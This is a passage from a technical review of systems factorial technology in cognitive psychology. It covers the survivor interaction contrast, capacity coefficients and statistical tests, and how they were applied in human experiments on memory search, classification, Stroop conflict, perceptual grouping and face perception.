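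Under parallel OR, suppose A is the faster channel when both lights are bright. Dimming the right light slows only B, which was losing anyway, so the HL response comes at the same time as the HH response. There is no gap between them for the SIC to be −1. (If B is the faster channel, the same is true of LH.)

Under parallel AND, suppose B is the slower channel when both lights are dim. Brightening the left light speeds up only A, and the response still occurs only when B finishes, so HL and LL coincide and the contrast never reaches +1.

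Under serial AND, the −1 stretch comes before the +1 stretch, and each lasts as long as the shorter of the two delays that dimming causes.

The measured SIC is the average of these step curves over all values of r. For parallel OR, none of the step curves goes below zero, so their average doesn't either. The same argument with the signs reversed proves the parallel AND result. For serial AND, the area accumulated up to any time t is zero or negative for every r, and the total area is zero. Averaging preserves both properties, so if the SIC leaves zero at all, the first area it encloses is negative.

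Suppose, for example, that the person is alert on half the trials, with the channel durations from the worked example, and drowsy on the other half, with every duration doubled. Under parallel OR, the SIC is +1 from 300 to 400 ms on alert trials and +1 from 600 to 800 ms on drowsy trials, so the measured SIC is +0.5 in each of those intervals. At 350 ms, the formula for independent channels would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which has the right sign but is too low because the channels slow down together.

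Zhang and Dzhafarov write their contrast with distribution functions instead of survivor functions. Each F is 1 − S and the 1s cancel, so their curve is the SIC with its sign reversed. It is never positive for parallel OR and never negative for parallel AND. Altieri also uses distribution functions, so anyone comparing results across this literature has to check which function each author uses.

Selective influence in this sense requires more than that dimming the right light leave the distribution of channel A's durations unchanged. Suppose A and B rise and fall in perfect step across trials in the HH, HL and LH conditions, but move in exactly opposite directions in LL. Each channel's own distribution could still be unaffected by the other channel's light, but no common source R could produce this pattern. If A's bright-light durations keep step with B's durations at both levels, and A's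 dim-light durations keep step with B's bright-light ones, then the two sets of dim-light durations must keep step as well. The pattern violates Landau's inequality, a condition on correlations known from quantum mechanics. An experimenter who records only the button press can't check this directly, because the separate durations are hidden.

### Other processes in the chain

The proof also covers processes that neither factor affects, such as moving a finger after detecting the lights. Zhang and Dzhafarov consider any network built by taking the faster of two processes, taking the slower of two, or adding their durations. The SIC is still never negative if the two channels of interest race each other somewhere inside such a network, and never positive if they run in parallel and both must finish. The time taken to move the finger adds to the total, and it can be correlated with the channels'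 durations as long as the factors don't affect it.

Serial channels are less robust. Suppose A runs before B, but the response also has to wait for a third process that starts when A does and takes 600 ms. The four response times change from 500, 700, 700 and 900 ms to 600, 700, 700 and 900 ms. The SIC is now −1 from 600 to 700 ms and +1 from 700 to 900 ms. This small dip followed by a larger rise is the coactive signature, even though the system pools nothing. It is another case of the slack that Schweickert described in 1978, because waiting for the third process removes 100 ms of the time that HH would have saved.

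If the third process can trigger the response by itself, the dip is instead larger than the rise. For example, when the third process takes 800 ms, the times are 500, 700, 700 and 800 ms. A dip with a larger rise therefore identifies a coactive system only if the researcher has reason to think no third process runs alongside the other two.

Zhang and Dzhafarov's theorems do not cover coactive systems, which have no separate completion times to combine. The parallel signatures hold for correlated channels and in larger networks, so a researcher can be more confident about them than about the difference between coactive processing and a serial AND system with other processes running alongside it.

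### The two experiments of 1995

Townsend and Nozawa tested individual observers, who had to detect one or two lights bright enough to see easily. They presented the lights dichoptically, with a separate image for each eye.

In the first experiment, trials with one target, two targets and no target were equally likely. Responses to two targets were consistently much slower than a race between two independent channels with unlimited capacity would have produced. This counts against coactive processing, which should be faster than such a race because both lights add to the same total. Later researchers have generally treated simple detection of this kind as parallel OR processing with limited capacity.

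In the second experiment, half of all trials had no target, and the result reversed, with responses to two targets faster than the race model predicted, as they would be in a coactive system. In 1992 Townsend had given a talk titled "Evidence that binocular detection is a parallel coactive system". But speed alone can't establish that the system is coactive, since separate parallel channels could also produce responses this fast if each one sped up the other.

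The share of empty trials, in which there is nothing to detect, seems to matter. When Hughes and Townsend made these trials rare in a 1998 study, capacity was limited again. Such a large effect would be hard to explain if the visual system always combined signals from the two eyes in one fixed way. People may instead change how they use the signals depending on what they expect. If so, an architecture inferred from one version of a task may not apply to another.

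## 1995 to 2017: capacity, statistical tests and more than two processes

### The capacity coefficient

The 1995 experiments compared how fast people responded to two lights with the speed of a race between independent channels. Townsend and Nozawa expressed this comparison as a function of time, the capacity coefficient C(t).

The baseline for C(t) is a parallel OR system with independent channels and unlimited capacity. Because the channels are independent, their survivor functions multiply, as in the SIC formula for parallel OR. Because capacity is unlimited, each of those functions is the same as when its light is on alone, so

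S_AB(t) = S_A(t) × S_B(t)

S_A and S_B come from the trials with one light, and S_AB comes from the trials with both. Suppose 400 ms after the start of a trial, the person has not responded on 50% of trials with only the left light and 60% of trials with only the right. The race model predicts that the person will not have responded on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of trials with both lights. If the observed percentage is 40%, the person is slower than the model predicts.

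To turn the product into a sum, we can take logarithms. The cumulative hazard function, H(t) = −log S(t), starts at zero and rises as the responses come in. The race model predicts that H_AB equals H_A + H_B, and the capacity coefficient is the ratio of the observed value to this prediction:

C_OR(t) = H_AB(t) / [H_A(t) + H_B(t)]

In the example, H_A is 0.693, H_B is 0.511 and H_AB is 0.916, so C is 0.916/(0.693 + 0.511), or 0.76. Raising the predicted survivor function to the power C gives the observed one, since 0.30 to the power 0.76 is 0.40.

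A value of 1 matches the race model and is called unlimited capacity. Values below 1 are called limited capacity, and values above 1 are called super capacity. These names describe performance, and several mechanisms can produce the same value. For example, suppose each channel alone has an exponential duration averaging 300 ms. A serial OR system also averages 300 ms with both lights on, because it stops after checking one. A parallel system that splits a fixed capacity between the channels slows each to an average of 600 ms, and the faster of the two averages 300 ms. C is 0.5 at every moment in both systems.

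Coactive systems can produce very high values of C. In the earlier example, a coactive system responds at the twelfth count. With two bright lights, it has responded by 150 ms on about 36% of trials, compared with about 2% with only the left light and about 0.2% with only the right, which makes C roughly 20. But values above 1 can also occur when separate channels speed each other up. Another possible cause, according to Houpt and colleagues, is that people pay less attention on single-target trials because those trials are easy.

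Lentz, He and Townsend (2014), in *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology*, had people detect a tone in noise with one ear or both. When both ears received identical sound, C was typically below 1 (limited capacity), meaning the second ear helped less than an independent second detector would have. When the experimenters inverted the tone's waveform in one ear, C rose significantly, especially when the tone was faint relative to the noise.

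### Capacity under an AND rule

In 2004 Townsend and Wenger published a version for AND tasks. Under this rule it is the distribution functions that multiply, so the race model predicts F_AB(t) = F_A(t) × F_B(t). With K(t) = log F(t), the coefficient is

C_AND(t) = [K_A(t) + K_B(t)] / K_AB(t)

The prediction is now in the numerator so that the values of C keep the same meaning, because K is negative and lies further from zero when responses are slow. If F_A is 0.5 and F_B is 0.6, the model predicts that the person will have responded on 30% of trials. If the actual figure is 20%, C is 1.204/1.609, or 0.75, and capacity is limited.

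In an AND task, a person presses only when both lights are on, so the experimenter has to collect the single-light response times for this comparison separately, for instance in blocks where only one light matters.

### Estimating and testing capacity

Researchers usually estimate H with the Nelson–Aalen estimator, which adds 1/n for each response, where n is the number of trials still without a response just before it. For the ten response times in the background section, the estimate at 400 ms is 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6, or about 0.65. Taking −log of the survivor function directly gives 0.69.

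To test for significance, Houpt and Townsend replaced the ratio with the difference H_AB − (H_A + H_B), because its variance is much easier to calculate. The reference value is then 0 instead of 1, and the test gives a z-score. A significant result means that at least one assumption of the race model is wrong, but the test does not identify which one.

The time a person takes to move a finger can also distort the capacity coefficient. A constant delay is harmless because it shifts all the curves equally. A variable delay makes capacity look lower than it is in OR tasks and higher than it is in AND tasks. Houpt and colleagues expect this distortion to be small when the delay contributes little to the variance of the response times.

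If selective influence holds, the SIC's signature does not depend on capacity, so the two measures complement each other. Fox and Houpt (2016), in *The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery*, used both to study people viewing an ordinary camera image together with a heat-sensing one. Capacity was limited when the two images were side by side, and more limited when they were merged into one. The SIC results ruled out serial viewing as the explanation for the limit with side-by-side images.

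### Checking the order of the conditions

Before interpreting an SIC, researchers check that the four survivor functions are in the expected order, with HH fastest, LL slowest, and LH and HL between them in either order.

The usual check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest vertical gap between their curves. R Documentation's *Calculate the Survivor Interaction Contrast* describes eight one-sided versions. Four test whether HH is faster than HL and LH, and whether HL and LH are faster than LL. These should all be significant. The other four test for the reverse order and should not be significant.

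With 100 trials in each condition, two survivor functions must differ by about 0.17 at some point for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A real but weak effect of brightness could therefore fail the check.

Passing it does not prove selective influence either. If dimming the left light also slowed the right channel a little, the four conditions could still come out in the expected order. Researchers can't test selective influence directly because they can't observe the separate channels. In the hearing experiment, the data did not pass the tests of selective influence, so Lentz and colleagues could not use the SIC to identify the architecture, although they could still report capacity.

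### A significance test for the SIC

For fifteen years after 1995, researchers had no formal test of whether a bump in an SIC was more than noise. *The Statistical Properties of the Survivor Interaction Contrast* (Houpt and Townsend, 2010) provided one by extending the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test from two distributions to four.

Their test uses the highest point of the observed SIC, D⁺, and the size of its lowest point, D⁻. Each gets its own one-sided test against the null hypothesis that the SIC is zero at all times. For large samples, the p-value is approximately

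p = e^(−2ND²)

where D is either D⁺ or D⁻, and N combines the numbers of trials in the four conditions:

1/N = 1/n_LL + 1/n_LH + 1/n_HL + 1/n_HH

With 100 trials in each condition, N is only 25, and D has to reach about 0.245 for p to fall to 0.05. The table gives this threshold for other sample sizes and the total number of trials in the experiment. The total depends on whether all nine kinds of trial are equally common or the experimenter uses equal numbers of trials with no light, only the left light, only the right light and both lights.

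| Trials in each condition | D needed for p = 0.05 | Total, nine kinds equally common | Total, equal numbers with no, left, right and both lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 450 | 800 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 1,900 | 0.056 | 17,100 | 30,400 |

The last row matches the SIC's peak in the exponential parallel OR example. Few people would complete 17,000 trials. Making all nine kinds of trial equally common reduces the number needed, and neither light then predicts the other. But it cuts the share of empty trials from a quarter to a ninth, and the early experiments suggest that this share can change how people process the lights.

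Some researchers have instead used bootstrapping, resampling the data many times to put a confidence interval around the SIC at each time point. Houpt and colleagues advise against this because an SIC has so many points that some intervals will exclude zero by chance. Correcting for this as if the points were independent makes it almost impossible to detect real deviations from zero. Houpt and Townsend avoid the problem by testing the curve's largest deviation from zero.

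### Combining the SIC and the MIC

D⁺ and D⁻ alone cannot separate serial AND from coactive processing, since both produce a dip and a rise. Researchers therefore also test whether the mean interaction contrast (MIC) differs from zero, using either an analysis of variance or a test on the ranks of the response times. The three results together point to one of the five combinations:

| Combination | D⁺ significant | D⁻ significant | MIC |
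|---|---|---|---|
| Serial OR | No | No | Not significant |
| Serial AND | Yes | Yes | Not significant |
| Parallel OR | Yes | No | Positive |
| Parallel AND | No | Yes | Negative |
| Coactive | Yes | Yes | Positive |

Tests on means can be more powerful than tests on whole distributions. The MIC in the exponential parallel OR example is +60 ms. With 100 trials per condition its standard error is about 59 ms, which is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors. About 370 trials per condition would make an observed MIC of 60 ms significant at the 5% level, compared with the 1,900 needed for the SIC. (The tutorial by Harding and colleagues halves the standard error, apparently by mistake. With their formula, an MIC of 60 ms would already look significant at 100 trials.)

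Coactive processing is the only row in which all three results have to be significant. Every other diagnosis depends on at least one non-significant result, which is common in small experiments. The method is therefore biased towards serial OR, the diagnosis when none of the three results is significant. Three non-significant results are good evidence for serial OR only if the experiment had enough trials to detect the SIC that a parallel system would have produced.

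To reduce this bias, Fox and Houpt used a significance level of 0.33 for D⁺ and D⁻ instead of the usual 0.05. With 100 trials per condition, this lowers the threshold from 0.245 to about 0.15. However, each test can then give a false positive up to a third of the time when the true SIC is flat, so Fox and Houpt checked their conclusions with a separate analysis of the MIC.

*Bayesian Analyses of the Survivor Interaction Contrast* (Houpt, Heathcote and colleagues, 2012) reports data in which one person's classification depends on the chosen significance level. Nine people did an OR task and an AND task. In the AND task, D⁻ was significant for all nine and D⁺ for none, as parallel AND predicts. In the OR task, D⁺ was significant for eight and D⁻ for none, as parallel OR predicts. The ninth person's D⁺ had a p-value of about 0.085, so this person looks like a serial processor at the 5% level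 and a parallel one at Fox and Houpt's level. The result at the 5% level more likely reflects a shortage of evidence than a different architecture.

The test also does not account for the order of the deviations. A curve that rose and then dipped would give the same results as one that dipped and then rose, but serial AND predicts only the second, so researchers still have to look at the curve.

### Bayesian tests

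A Bayesian test can measure evidence for a flat SIC as well as against it. Houpt, Heathcote and their co-authors tried two versions.

The first is parametric, meaning it assumes a particular family of distributions for the channel durations. They chose the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long noisy evidence with a steady upward drift takes to reach a threshold. They fitted all five combinations to the four sets of response times and compared the fits.

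The second method makes no assumption about the channels. It starts with a prior that allows a wide range of response time distributions in each condition, and updates it with the data. The researcher then compares how often a given SIC shape, such as entirely negative, appears before and after the update. The ratio is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support that shape. For all nine people in the AND task, the Bayes factor for parallel AND was above 7. Because no estimated curve is exactly zero everywhere, the researcher must also decide how close to zero counts as flat. In their simulations, the team counted an SIC as flat if it stayed within 0.1 of zero.

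They compared this second test with the 2010 test on simulated data from known systems. In one set of simulations, the 2010 test identified at least 96% of cases correctly for every system except serial AND, for which it was correct in 80%. The table shows another set, in which the 2010 test did much worse on the two systems whose curves have both a dip and a rise.

| True system | Correct with the 2010 test | Correct with the second Bayesian test |
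|---|---|---|
| Serial OR | 93% | 79% |
| Serial AND | 41% | 77% |
| Parallel OR | 100% | 79% |
| Parallel AND | 100% | 96% |
| Coactive | 50% | 100% |

The 2010 test labelled 56% of the serial AND cases as parallel AND, and half of the coactive cases as parallel OR. We would expect these errors if the test detected the more prominent part of the curve and missed the other. In a coactive system the dip is smaller than the rise, and in a serial AND system the rise is often longer and lower than the dip. Although the test scored perfectly on the parallel systems, a diagnosis of parallel processing can still be wrong, because the test gives the same label to some serial and coactive systems.

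The parametric test identified at least 98% of cases correctly when the simulated channels matched its assumptions. On the data from the nine people, its conclusions differed from those of the other two tests. The test did not yet account for time spent outside the two channels, such as the time taken to move a finger, and the team listed this as something to add.

Houpt and Fifić developed another Bayesian method, which Fox and Houpt used for their check. It estimates the MIC for each person and for the group, and gives the probabilities that the MIC is zero, positive or negative. Fox and Houpt started with 50% for zero and 25% each for positive and negative, because they treated the two serial and two parallel combinations as equally likely. Including coactive processing as a fifth, equally likely combination would have made the starting probabilities 40% for zero, 40% for positive and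 20% for negative. The method can't distinguish all five combinations because it uses only mean response times.

### The sft package

Houpt and colleagues published these methods as sft, a free package for the statistical language R. Its main function, sic, takes the response times from the four conditions and returns the SIC, the eight order checks, and the tests of D⁺, D⁻ and the MIC. Other functions calculate the OR and AND capacity coefficients, test them against the race model, and repeat the analyses for each person in a group. RDocumentation (2025) lists version 2.4, from April 2025, with about 250 downloads a month.

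The package makes the calculations easy, but users still need to know the theory. The help page for sic describes the serial AND and coactive curves as positive first and then negative, but the formula on the same page makes them negative first.

### Three or more channels

In 2013 Yang, Fifić and Townsend extended the SIC to any number of processes. With a third light, the contrast is the difference between two ordinary SICs, one with the third light dim and one with it bright:

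SIC₃(t) = [S_LLL(t) − S_LHL(t) − S_HLL(t) + S_HHL(t)] − [S_LLH(t) − S_LHH(t) − S_HLH(t) + S_HHH(t)]

Each further light doubles the number of terms. A condition's term is added if the number of bright lights is even and subtracted if it is odd.

For n independent parallel channels under an OR rule, the contrast factorizes into n brackets, one for each channel:

[S_1L(t) − S_1H(t)] × [S_2L(t) − S_2H(t)] × … × [S_nL(t) − S_nH(t)]

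No bracket can be negative, so the contrast is never negative, however many channels there are. Under an AND rule it is

−[F_1L(t) − F_1H(t)] × [F_2L(t) − F_2H(t)] × … × [F_nL(t) − F_nH(t)]

Here no bracket can be positive, because a channel is at least as likely to have finished when its light is bright. An even number of such brackets has a positive or zero product, and the minus sign in front makes the contrast negative or zero. An odd number makes it positive or zero. The parallel AND contrast is therefore negative for two channels, positive for three and negative for four. Zhang and Dzhafarov extended their proof to more than two processes, showing that these signs don't depend on independence.

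With three channels, both parallel systems give a positive contrast, and their curves can even be identical. Suppose each channel takes exactly 100 ms when its light is bright and 200 ms when it is dim. Under an OR rule, the response comes at 200 ms if all three lights are dim and at 100 ms otherwise. Under an AND rule, it comes at 100 ms if all three are bright and at 200 ms otherwise. In both cases the contrast is +1 from 100 to 200 ms and zero the rest of the time.

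A researcher can still use the same data to distinguish the two rules by looking at two channels at a time. With the third light dim, the ordinary SIC for the other two is +1 from 100 to 200 ms under OR and flat under AND. With the third light bright, it is flat under OR and −1 from 100 to 200 ms under AND.

A serial OR system gives a flat contrast for any number of channels, provided the chance of checking each light first stays the same in all conditions. A serial AND system with the durations above responds after 300, 400, 500 or 600 ms, depending on how many lights are dim. Its contrast is +1 from 300 to 400 ms, −2 from 400 to 500 ms and +1 from 500 to 600 ms, so it crosses zero twice instead of once.

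Including every combination of bright and dim for n channels takes 2ⁿ conditions, which is eight for three channels, 16 for four and 32 for five. The number of trials grows faster than the number of conditions because each extra condition adds sampling error to the contrast. With 100 trials per condition, two channels need 400 trials with all lights on. To keep the same precision, three channels need 200 trials in each of eight conditions, or 1,600 in total, and four channels need 6,400.

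The contrast curve also becomes shallower as channels are added to a parallel system, so there is less to detect. If dimming each light changes its own channel's survivor function by 0.3 at some moment, the contrast at that moment has a magnitude of 0.09 for two channels, 0.027 for three and about 0.008 for four.

Measuring capacity with many channels takes far fewer conditions. The OR coefficient becomes the cumulative hazard with all n lights on, divided by the sum of the cumulative hazards for each light alone, so an experimenter needs only n + 1 conditions at a single level of brightness.

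## What experiments on people found, 2004 to 2025

### Searching memory

Sternberg's 1966 finding that response time rises in a straight line with list length had not settled whether people search short-term memory serially or in parallel. In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić returned to the question with the SIC, which does not rely on that relationship, so they could use lists of just two items.

Five people in Belgrade memorized two nonsense words on each trial, waited, then saw a test word and said whether it was one of the two. The factors were how different each memorized word sounded from the test word. If the test word is NAL, people reject FAS quickly (H) but take longer to reject MAL (L). Townsend and Fifić analysed only the trials where the test word was not on the list. Answering "no" correctly requires rejecting both words, so the task forces an AND rule. Under that rule, the SIC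 should dip and then rise in a serial system and only dip in a parallel one.

The delay before the test word was either 700 or 2,000 ms. Each person did about 5,600 trials, with 300 to 400 in each condition at each delay, and the average error rate was below 1%. In the table, an asterisk marks an MIC that differs significantly from zero.

| Participant | MIC, 700 ms delay | MIC, 2,000 ms delay | Diagnosis |
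|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 ms | −7 ms | Serial at both delays |
| 2 | −5 ms | −21 ms* | Serial, then parallel |
| 3 | −37 ms* | −43 ms* | Parallel at both delays |
| 4 | −15 ms | −27 ms* | Serial, then parallel |
| 5 | −10 ms | −36 ms* | Serial, then parallel |

(Townsend and Fifić describe participant 4's curve at the short delay as more positive than negative, which would make the MIC positive, so that minus sign may be a slip.)

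Averaging the five people's data would have made the effects look additive, and everyone would have seemed to process serially. The SIC curves mostly supported the individual diagnoses. They dipped and rose where the MIC was near zero and were mostly negative where it was significant.

Other researchers had expected a short delay to encourage parallel search, but these results suggested the opposite. Townsend and Fifić called the effect of delay "extremely tentative", and the standard errors support that caution. Dividing each MIC by the square root of its F statistic gives its approximate standard error. For participants 2 and 5, the MIC changed by 16 and 26 ms between the delays, with standard errors of about 14 and 23 ms, so neither person clearly switched. The evidence for a difference between participants 1 and 3 is stronger. Averaged over both delays, their MICs differ by 31 ms, with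 a standard error of about 12 ms.

### A test with a partly known answer

Nobody knew beforehand how these five people searched their memories, so the experiment could not show whether the method gives the right answer. In 2008, Fifić, Nosofsky and Townsend tried the method on a task for which older research had already suggested part of the answer (*Information-Processing Architectures in Multidimensional Classification*).

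That research distinguishes integral from separable dimensions. The brightness and saturation of a colour are integral, which means people have trouble attending to one and ignoring the other. They judge one more slowly when the other varies at random, and faster when the two vary together. Neither happens with separable dimensions, such as the shape and colour of a figure. Fifić and colleagues reasoned that people must pool integral dimensions before deciding, so the SIC should be coactive for integral dimensions but not for separable ones. The older research gave no reason to expect serial rather than parallel processing of separable dimensions.

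Fifić and colleagues had people sort pictures into two categories. A picture belonged to category A only if it was past a boundary on both dimensions, so this was also an AND task. Values far from a boundary were easy to judge (H) and values close to it were hard (L). Seven people classified pictures with separable dimensions, the saturation of a red rectangle and the position of a vertical line. Eight classified patches of colour that varied in brightness and saturation. Everyone did five sessions of 744 trials. The researchers discarded the first session as practice, which left about 370 trials per person in each of the four conditions. They did not study capacity.

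With separable dimensions, five people had the serial AND signature and two had the parallel AND signature. With integral dimensions, seven of the eight people had the coactive signature and significantly positive MICs. The eighth misclassified 31% of LL pictures, and simulations by Fifić and colleagues suggest that so many errors can hide a coactive signature. The results were therefore as expected for 14 of the 15 people.

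This is good evidence that the SIC tracks a real difference between the two kinds of stimulus, but weaker evidence that the difference is coactive processing, because that expectation came from other behavioural experiments rather than from direct observation of the mechanism. Fifić and colleagues mention two rival explanations. One is that two parallel channels help each other. The other is that people compare each picture with examples they remember, and preliminary simulations of this model also produced coactive signatures. Selective influence is doubtful here too, because changing a colour's saturation can change how bright it looks. To guard against this, the team used two sets of colours, and both produced the coactive pattern.

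The split between serial and parallel people is less convincing. One of the two people diagnosed as parallel had an interaction with a p-value of 0.084. The other misclassified 39% of LL pictures, and their response times became additive in the later sessions.

The team had also tried an OR version in pilot work, but had great difficulty finding stimuli that separated the response times in the four conditions. This is a common problem. Fifić and Little, in *Stretching Mental Processes*, call developing suitable manipulations the major obstacle to using the method in new tasks.

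### Detection under OR and AND rules

Results are more uniform when people detect simple targets. In experiments that Eidels, Townsend, Hughes and Perry reported in 2015, people detected visual targets under OR and AND instructions. They processed the targets in parallel, with limited capacity, and used the stopping rule that suited the instructions. In 2012 Houpt, Heathcote and their co-authors analysed OR and AND data from nine people, eight of whom had the parallel signature under both rules.

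Eidels and his co-authors also applied an older measure, a similar contrast computed from accuracy instead of response times. They showed that this measure cannot distinguish serial from parallel processing, so the conclusion about architecture depends on the response times.

### When the two sources disagree

In all these experiments, the SIC uses trials on which both sources of information support the same response. *How Do Information Processing Systems Deal with Conflicting Information?*, by Little, Eidels and colleagues (2018), introduced the conflict contrast function (CCF), a measure for trials on which the sources support different responses.

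They first applied it to a version of the Stroop task that Eidels, Townsend and Algom had published in 2010. People saw the word RED or GREEN printed in red or green ink and pressed "yes" if the word was RED, the ink was red, or both. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the ink is enough for a "yes", but the word points to "no". The experimenters also varied how legible the word was and how saturated the ink was, so the conflicting source could be strong (H) or weak (L).

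Let S_1H(t) be the survivor function when the ink is red and the word GREEN is easy to read, and S_1L(t) the function when the word is hard to read. Let S_2H(t) and S_2L(t) be the functions when the word is RED and the ink is a strong or a weak green. Then

CCF(t) = [log S_1H(t) − log S_1L(t)] + [log S_2H(t) − log S_2L(t)]

Suppose that at 400 ms a person has not yet responded on 40% of trials with an easily legible GREEN and 50% of trials with a faint one. The first bracket is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or −0.22. It is negative because the weak conflicting word delayed the person more than the strong one did. The sign of the whole function depends on the system:

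- Parallel OR: the CCF is zero. The channel for the red source triggers the response, and the speed of the other channel makes no difference.
- Serial OR: the CCF is negative. A person who checks the green source first has to finish with it before finding the red one, and a weak source takes longer.
- Serial AND and parallel AND: the CCF is negative, because the response always waits for the green source.
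- Coactive: the CCF is positive. The green source counts against "yes" in the common total, and a strong one counts against it more.

Adding the two brackets also accounts for people who always check the sources in the same order. For someone who always checks the ink first, the first bracket, where the ink is red, is zero, but the second is negative.

The predictions depend on context invariance, the assumption that a channel handles the red source at the same speed whatever appears with it. They also require the channel for the conflicting source to be slower when that source is weak.

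#### The Stroop data

Five people saw each of 16 stimuli 400 times. The original SIC results indicated parallel OR processing when the word RED was in red ink, and serial AND processing when the word GREEN was in green ink. With the clearest stimuli, people took 355 ms on average to respond to RED in red and 397 ms to GREEN in red.

The CCF was below zero for all five people, whether the red source was strong or weak. If the assumptions hold, this rules out parallel OR and coactive processing of the conflicting stimuli. The result is hard to reconcile with most models of the Stroop effect, which pool the word and the colour into one decision. Little and colleagues concluded that people change their architecture or stopping rule when they detect a conflict, but warned that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

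The explanation requires people to notice the conflict early enough to change how they process it. A simpler possibility is a parallel system that shares a fixed capacity, like the one that produced the straight line in memory search. Suppose the word needs 200 ms at full capacity and the ink needs 300 ms, and each channel works at half speed while both are running.

| Stimulus | What happens | Response time |
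|---|---|---|
| RED in red | The word channel finishes first and triggers "yes" | 400 ms |
| GREEN in green | The word channel finishes at 400 ms, and the ink channel does its last 100 ms of work at full speed | 500 ms |
| GREEN in red | The ink channel triggers "yes", after the word channel has finished and released its capacity | 500 ms |
| Fainter GREEN in red (word needs 250 ms) | The word channel releases its capacity later | 550 ms |

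With RED in red, the channels race, so the SIC has the parallel OR signature. With GREEN in green, the response time is always the sum of the two durations, as in a serial AND system. With GREEN in red, a weaker word causes a longer delay, so the CCF is negative. One parallel system can therefore produce all three results without changing its architecture.

It can do this because slowing one channel delays the moment when the other gets the full capacity, which violates the method's assumptions of selective influence and context invariance. The same system would also look serial in any AND task, including the memory search of 2004 and the separable classification of 2008. The serial diagnoses in those experiments therefore depend on the assumption that the two channels did not share capacity in this way.

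#### The classification data

Little and colleagues also reanalysed two classification experiments from 2011 and 2013, with four people in each. The categories resembled those used in 2008. They calculated the SIC from the category that required both dimensions and the CCF from the other category, so the two measures used different trials from the same people.

In the 2011 experiment, people classified silhouettes of lamps by two separable dimensions, the width of the base and the curve of the top. All four SICs looked serial and all four CCFs were below zero, although for at least one person the confidence interval included zero. In the 2013 experiment, the dimensions were integral, and all four CCFs were above zero, as coactive processing predicts.

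Two of the four SICs in the 2013 experiment were less clear. One person's curve went negative again at about 800 ms, where the LL and LH survivor functions crossed, which violates the assumption of stochastic dominance. Another person's curve had no early dip, which would normally indicate a parallel OR system. Little and colleagues rejected this diagnosis because nobody could classify the pictures accurately from one dimension. They suspected that the fastest responses in the four conditions were too similar for the dip to appear. The positive CCF also counts against a parallel OR system, which would have produced a CCF of zero.

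The CCF is therefore useful for confirming or rejecting coactive processing. It doesn't distinguish between serial OR, serial AND and parallel AND, because it is negative for all three.

### Grouped squares

Johansson and Ulrich (2024), in *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, studied how people see separate objects as belonging together. People looked at a four-by-four grid of squares and said whether the squares formed rows or columns. The squares were grouped by distance, by brightness, or by both. People are usually faster at seeing groups based on distance, and Johansson and Ulrich asked whether this is because the visual system handles distance first.

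In their first experiment, 54 people judged one cue and ignored the other. Conflicting distances slowed judgements of brightness groups, but judgements of distance groups took the same time whether brightness agreed or disagreed. This suggests that distance affects the brightness judgement but brightness doesn't affect the distance judgement, as would happen if people processed distance first.

The second experiment used the double factorial design with 55 people. The two factors were the strengths of the distance and brightness cues. When both cues were present they always agreed, so an OR rule was enough. Capacity was limited for 54 people when the cues were weak and for 52 when they were strong. Most people had no significant dip, rise or MIC, as a serial OR model predicts.

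However, each person did only 288 trials, or 36 in each condition. With so few trials, D has to reach 0.41 before a rise or dip is significant at the 5% level. The effects of the two factors multiply in an independent parallel OR system, so to produce a peak that high, each factor would have to change its channel's survivor function by about 0.64 at the same moment. Most parallel systems would fail this test and look serial.

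Other parts of the data also count against a simple serial OR system. Eight people had a significant rise and two had a significant dip, whereas false alarms from a serial OR system should be split about equally between rises and dips. Six of the eight also had a non-zero MIC. A serial OR system should not produce an interaction between the two cues, but across the whole group, the best model of mean response time included one, with a Bayes factor of roughly three over a model without it. The strength of the brightness cue also affected responses when both cues were present, which would not happen if people always dealt with distance first and then stopped.

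Johansson and Ulrich acknowledge that some participants may have worked in parallel and recommend testing fewer people with many more trials each. The first experiment provides better evidence for an order of processing than the SICs from the second.

### Faces

Many psychologists think people process faces holistically rather than as collections of features. Much of the evidence comes from the composite-face task, in which people look for changes in one half of a face and try to ignore the other half. The other half interferes more when the two halves line up. Coactive processing would explain this, but channels that stay separate can also produce interference.

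Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, made schematic faces that varied in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. After confirming that these faces produced the usual composite effect, they had people classify them under an AND rule and found no strong evidence of coactive processing. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people process the top and bottom halves in parallel on some trials and one after the other on the rest. Splitting the face increased the share of serial trials.

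A mixture like this is not among the five standard combinations. If its proportions are the same in all four conditions, its SIC is a weighted average of the serial and parallel curves. Suppose half the trials are of each kind, and the channels take 200 and 300 ms with H features and 400 and 500 ms with L features. The SIC is then −0.5 from 300 to 400 ms and from 500 to 700 ms, and +0.5 from 700 to 900 ms. The curve dips and then rises, as in serial AND, but the MIC is negative (−50 ms), as in parallel AND. Researchers therefore have to fit models to the response times to identify a mixture, as Cheng and Little did.

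Other experiments on faces gave different results. Cheng and Little report that Fifić and Townsend, using similar schematic faces in 2010, found mainly parallel OR processing when one feature was enough and some evidence of coactive processing when people needed both. Cheng and Little also describe work by Yang and colleagues in which people processed the features of faces from their own racial group in parallel but used serial OR processing for faces from another group.

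People can also differ in how they combine the dimensions of the same kind of face. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, by Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), used faces made by blending four photographs in different proportions. The blends vary along two dimensions that have no obvious names, so people should find it very hard to attend to one at a time. Among 16 people in two experiments, some processed the dimensions coactively, but others processed them in parallel and could stop after one.

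#### Groups of faces

Fitousi (2025), in *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, compared how people judge the average emotion of a group of faces with how they search the group for a face with a particular emotion. Fitousi varied the number of faces and measured the capacity coefficient, which was above 1 for averaging and below 1 for searching. Fitousi concluded that averaging is coactive, and that searching is either serial or parallel with channels that inhibit each other.

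Separate channels that help each other could also explain the averaging result. Another weakness in the comparison between the tasks is that Fitousi used the AND coefficient for averaging, on the grounds that people need to look at all the faces, but the OR coefficient for searching. The AND coefficient compares people with a race model in which every face must be processed before the response, so anyone who responds before processing them all will appear to have super capacity.

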